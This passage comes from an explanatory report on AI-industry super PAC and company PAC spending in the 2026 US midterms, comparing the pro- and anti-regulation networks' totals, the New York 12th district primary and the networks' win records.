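The network also spent money on state politics, which the federal totals don't include. Axios reported that it sent $3 million to a Florida committee early in 2026, and KERA News (2026) reported that it had funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

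### Public First

Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and copied its structure. It supports stronger rules for AI developers. Its lead super PAC, also called Public First, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Utah congressman Chris Stewart, supports Republicans. The nonprofit Public First Action heads the network.

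The donors behind most of this network's election money are not publicly known. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the company's $40 million for elections, so the money must have come from other, unnamed donors.

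Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". That is roughly true of the lead super PAC if employees' personal gifts count as the company's, but the available records don't support it for the network's election spending, because named gifts from Anthropic employees would cover only about an eighth of the total. The network campaigns for transparency from AI developers but has been much less open about its own donors than Leading the Future has.

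### Counting each dollar once

This table shows what each committee spent on federal candidates through November 11, according to PaidForPolitics.

| Committee | Position on AI rules | Role | Outside spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter | Funds Think Big and American Mission | $0 |
| Think Big | Lighter | Spends on Democratic candidates | $19.7 million |
| American Mission | Lighter | Spends on Republican candidates | $16.3 million |
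| Public First | Stronger | Funds other super PACs | $0 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Stronger | Spends on Democratic candidates | $18.9 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Stronger | Spends on Republican candidates | $7.9 million |

The lighter-regulation side spent $36.0 million and the stronger-regulation side $26.8 million.

Transfers between committees make it easy to count the same money twice. Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter. It reported sending the $20 million, and the two super PACs reported the money when they received it and again when they spent it on advertisements. Across the whole election, groups on the lighter-regulation side gave $47.0 million to other political committees. Adding that to the $36.0 million of outside spending would give $83 million, more than twice what the network spent on candidates.

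On the other side, money can pass through even more accounts. Public First's FEC report shows $1 million in receipts from outside the usual donor categories, which Citation Needed's tracker lists as a gift from Public First Action on February 24. By the end of March, Public First had passed $1.04 million to other committees. If one of them spent the money on advertising, the same $1 million would appear in three organizations' accounts. Only the payment for the advertising belongs in a total of outside spending.

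Sataua puts AI super PAC spending higher, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and seems to cover more groups. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, the tracker counts $4.8 million in support of the Republican Darline Graham, while PaidForPolitics attributes $2.3 million of spending on Graham to American Mission. Most of the difference probably came from Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) links both groups to Leading the Future, but Sataua links only American Mission to it.

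### Meta's state committees

Meta has put its election money mainly into state politics. One of its committees, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on California state candidates from both parties who favor AI-friendly policies, according to Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future*.

Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* put Meta's expected spending at roughly $65 million. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) had found only $1.9 million in independent expenditures by Meta's committees as of June 22. The final figure may be far higher, since that count stopped more than four months before the election. Groups that spend on state races generally report to state agencies rather than the FEC, which makes a national total hard to assemble.

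AnthroPAC gives to candidates for Congress, while Meta's state committees mostly tried to influence state legislatures. Both have a stake in whether federal law preempts state AI laws.

### Why the spring totals were so far apart

In April 2026, some sources put the AI industry's midterm money at $185 million and others at more than $300 million. Both figures were much larger than what anyone had spent.

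The figures for Leading the Future alone show how this happens:

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending the group had pledged by March 2026 | More than $100 million |
| Money the network said in April that it had raised | More than $140 million |
| Money it had reported raising by March 31 | About $75.8 million |
| Outside spending on federal candidates through November 11 | $36.0 million |

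The third figure adds $50.8 million for 2025, from Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), to the $25 million that Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave in the first quarter of 2026. The difference between that total and the $140 million could be pledges that had not been paid, or money in affiliated groups that don't report to the FEC.

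The $185 million figure comes from *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. It equals the sum of three widely reported numbers, and was probably calculated by adding them: $100 million for Leading the Future, $65 million for Meta and $20 million for Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. If so, it combines two spending plans with a gift that could not be used for election spending. When the post appeared, Public First's super PACs had spent $3.48 million.

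The higher total includes Innovation Council, a group that former Trump aide Taylor Budowich announced at the end of March. It would spend $100 million to promote the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* put the money already committed by AI companies and executives at nearly $200 million, so the new group brings the total to almost $300 million. The total passes $300 million if Leading the Future is counted at the $140 million it said it had raised instead of the $100 million it pledged.

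Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* finds that AI industry sources contributed more than $207 million to 851 federal recipients in the 2026 cycle. This total counts money given rather than pledged, but much of the money had little to do with electing members of Congress who favor particular AI policies. It includes $42 million listed under Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot, and $23.8 million for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC.

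By November the two main networks had spent about a third of the $185 million. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan.

### The New York 12th district primary

More than a third of the two networks' spending went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open congressional seat in a district so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly win the general election.

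Leading the Future's side spent first. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government. By the end of the race, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $15.0 million supporting Bores and Think Big $8.2 million opposing him.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than PaidForPolitics does. Almost all of the difference is in the support for Bores, which Citation Needed also puts lower than PaidForPolitics does, at $13.2 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million for Bores because it includes other groups that favor AI safety rules, such as Dream NYC. Outside spending in the race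 totaled more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Bores lost on June 23. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but it is hard to know whether the group's spending caused his defeat. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Public First also spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so he should have won if AI super PAC money had decided the race.

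Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost the race, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would take cues from neither. Citation Needed's tracker scores races by whether the opposed candidate lost. By that measure, the race was a success for the lighter-regulation side, despite Lasher's support for regulation.

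Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to see that they would be attacked if they wrote AI laws without the industry, while Public First wanted them to see that they would have help. In an election-night statement reported by WYSU (2026), the losing side argued that people had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". The losing side had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim has some support, since Bores attracted $15 million in support partly because Leading the Future had made him a target. A better test of the signal's effect will be whether state legislators keep sponsoring AI bills.

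### What AnthroPAC could have added in New York

AnthroPAC could have given Bores's primary campaign at most $3,500, and Google's long-established PAC could have given at most $5,000. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about 4,300 times AnthroPAC's limit.

AnthroPAC could also have bought its own advertisements for Bores, since company PACs may make independent expenditures. But spending everything it had raised by late May would have added less than 1% to what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent. AnthroPAC is bipartisan, and the advertisements would have used the money for its first contributions to support a single Democrat, under Anthropic's name, in a race where voters were already hearing about AI companies' money.

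AnthroPAC could still have given $3,500 directly to Bores's campaign and discussed the gift with him and his staff, which Jobs and Democracy PAC could not do. The campaign could have spent the money on anything it needed. Anthropic's employees were already giving directly to the campaign. Their personal gifts totaled $263,000, 75 times what AnthroPAC could have contributed.

### Is a dollar given directly worth more?

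Political professionals call money given to campaigns "hard money", and Transformer argued in May that it could be AI safety's "secret weapon" in the midterms. The main reason is that the campaign decides how to spend it, whether on staff, rallies or the message that does best in its own polling. A super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs, since the two are not allowed to coordinate. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and outside help second.

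Federal law also requires broadcasters to sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs have no such right, so the same advertisement can cost them considerably more.

Transformer also argued that super PACs lose a significant share of their money to high salaries. Public First's own report shows little sign of this. It lists about $77,000 in operating costs for the first half of 2026, less than 2% of the group's total spending. But Public First's job was to pass money to other committees, so someone else may have paid the staff and consultants who worked on the campaigns. Either way, AnthroPAC has an advantage because Anthropic can pay its overhead.

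Outside money can also hurt the person it is meant to help. Public First's support for Bores let his opponents accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" because of the AI industry's support for her. A small contribution attracts less attention. However, a candidate can truthfully say that they had no control over a super PAC's advertisements, but they chose to accept a check from AnthroPAC, and their campaign's report lists it under Anthropic's name.

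These are good reasons to prefer giving directly to campaigns, but the contribution limits keep the total effect small. Suppose a dollar given to a campaign is worth three spent by a super PAC, which is a generous guess. A $3,500 gift would then be worth $10,500 of outside spending. All of AnthroPAC's gifts to 81 candidates would be worth about $595,000, only slightly more than Think Big and American Mission spent on the average candidate they supported.

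The argument also depends on the campaign needing the money. Transformer was writing about employees' gifts to candidates like Bores, who faced competitive primaries. Most of AnthroPAC's recipients held safe seats, and another $2,500 would hardly change their chances, even if a direct dollar buys more than a super PAC's. With these recipients, a direct contribution is useful because the politician knows who gave it and has agreed to take it. That may well make a direct dollar worth more than a super PAC's to Anthropic's lobbyists, even if it isn't worth more to a campaign.

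### How the super PACs' candidates did

Both networks had excellent records before November. CNBC reported that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by early July, 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost.

Records like this are weak evidence of a group's power, because the group picks its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that others in the technology industry have imitated. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money was spent on losing candidates.

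The AI networks avoided most competitive general elections. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centers. Spending early also made practical sense, because in a safe district the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

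The table shows some of the closer races they did enter. The amounts include spending in primaries and come from Sataua, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Citation Needed.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), partly from Building the Future | Lighter | Graham lost |
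| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lighter | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lighter | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Lighter | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th district | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Stronger | Singer lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Stronger | Marques lost |
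| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Stronger | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Stronger | Ricketts won |

The lighter-regulation side got the result it wanted in one of its four entries, and the stronger-regulation side in two of four. Eight entries are too few to show that either side chose or campaigned better, and the candidates' party explains the results at least as well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and six of the seven Republicans in the table lost. Public First got a result it wanted by opposing one of those Republicans, and Leading the Future got one by supporting a Democrat.

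PaidForPolitics gives both networks a much better record, finding that 69% of the lighter-regulation side's money in called races backed the winner, as did 77% of the stronger-regulation side's. But it counts only general election spending, which came to $6.8 million for the lighter-regulation side and $1.1 million for the other. Public First spent its $960,000 for Marques in his primary, so his defeat in November barely affects its side's percentage. That money could reasonably count as a success, because Marques won the nomination, or as a failure, because he never reached Congress. Safe seats also raise the percentages, as they did for Fairshake.

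White's totals for the whole election are less useful for judging the AI groups because they combine crypto and AI spending. In the competitive races called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry spent about $64 million of that $74.7 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

AnthroPAC's recipients did not match either network's choices. They included Julia Letlow, on whom American Mission spent $1.2 million; Ricketts, whom Defending Our Values PAC supported; and Don Davis, the Democrat who beat Buckhout in North Carolina. White's articles also identify two more recipients who lost, the Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Bill Huizenga of Michigan. The crypto industry spent its $64 million to help Husted.
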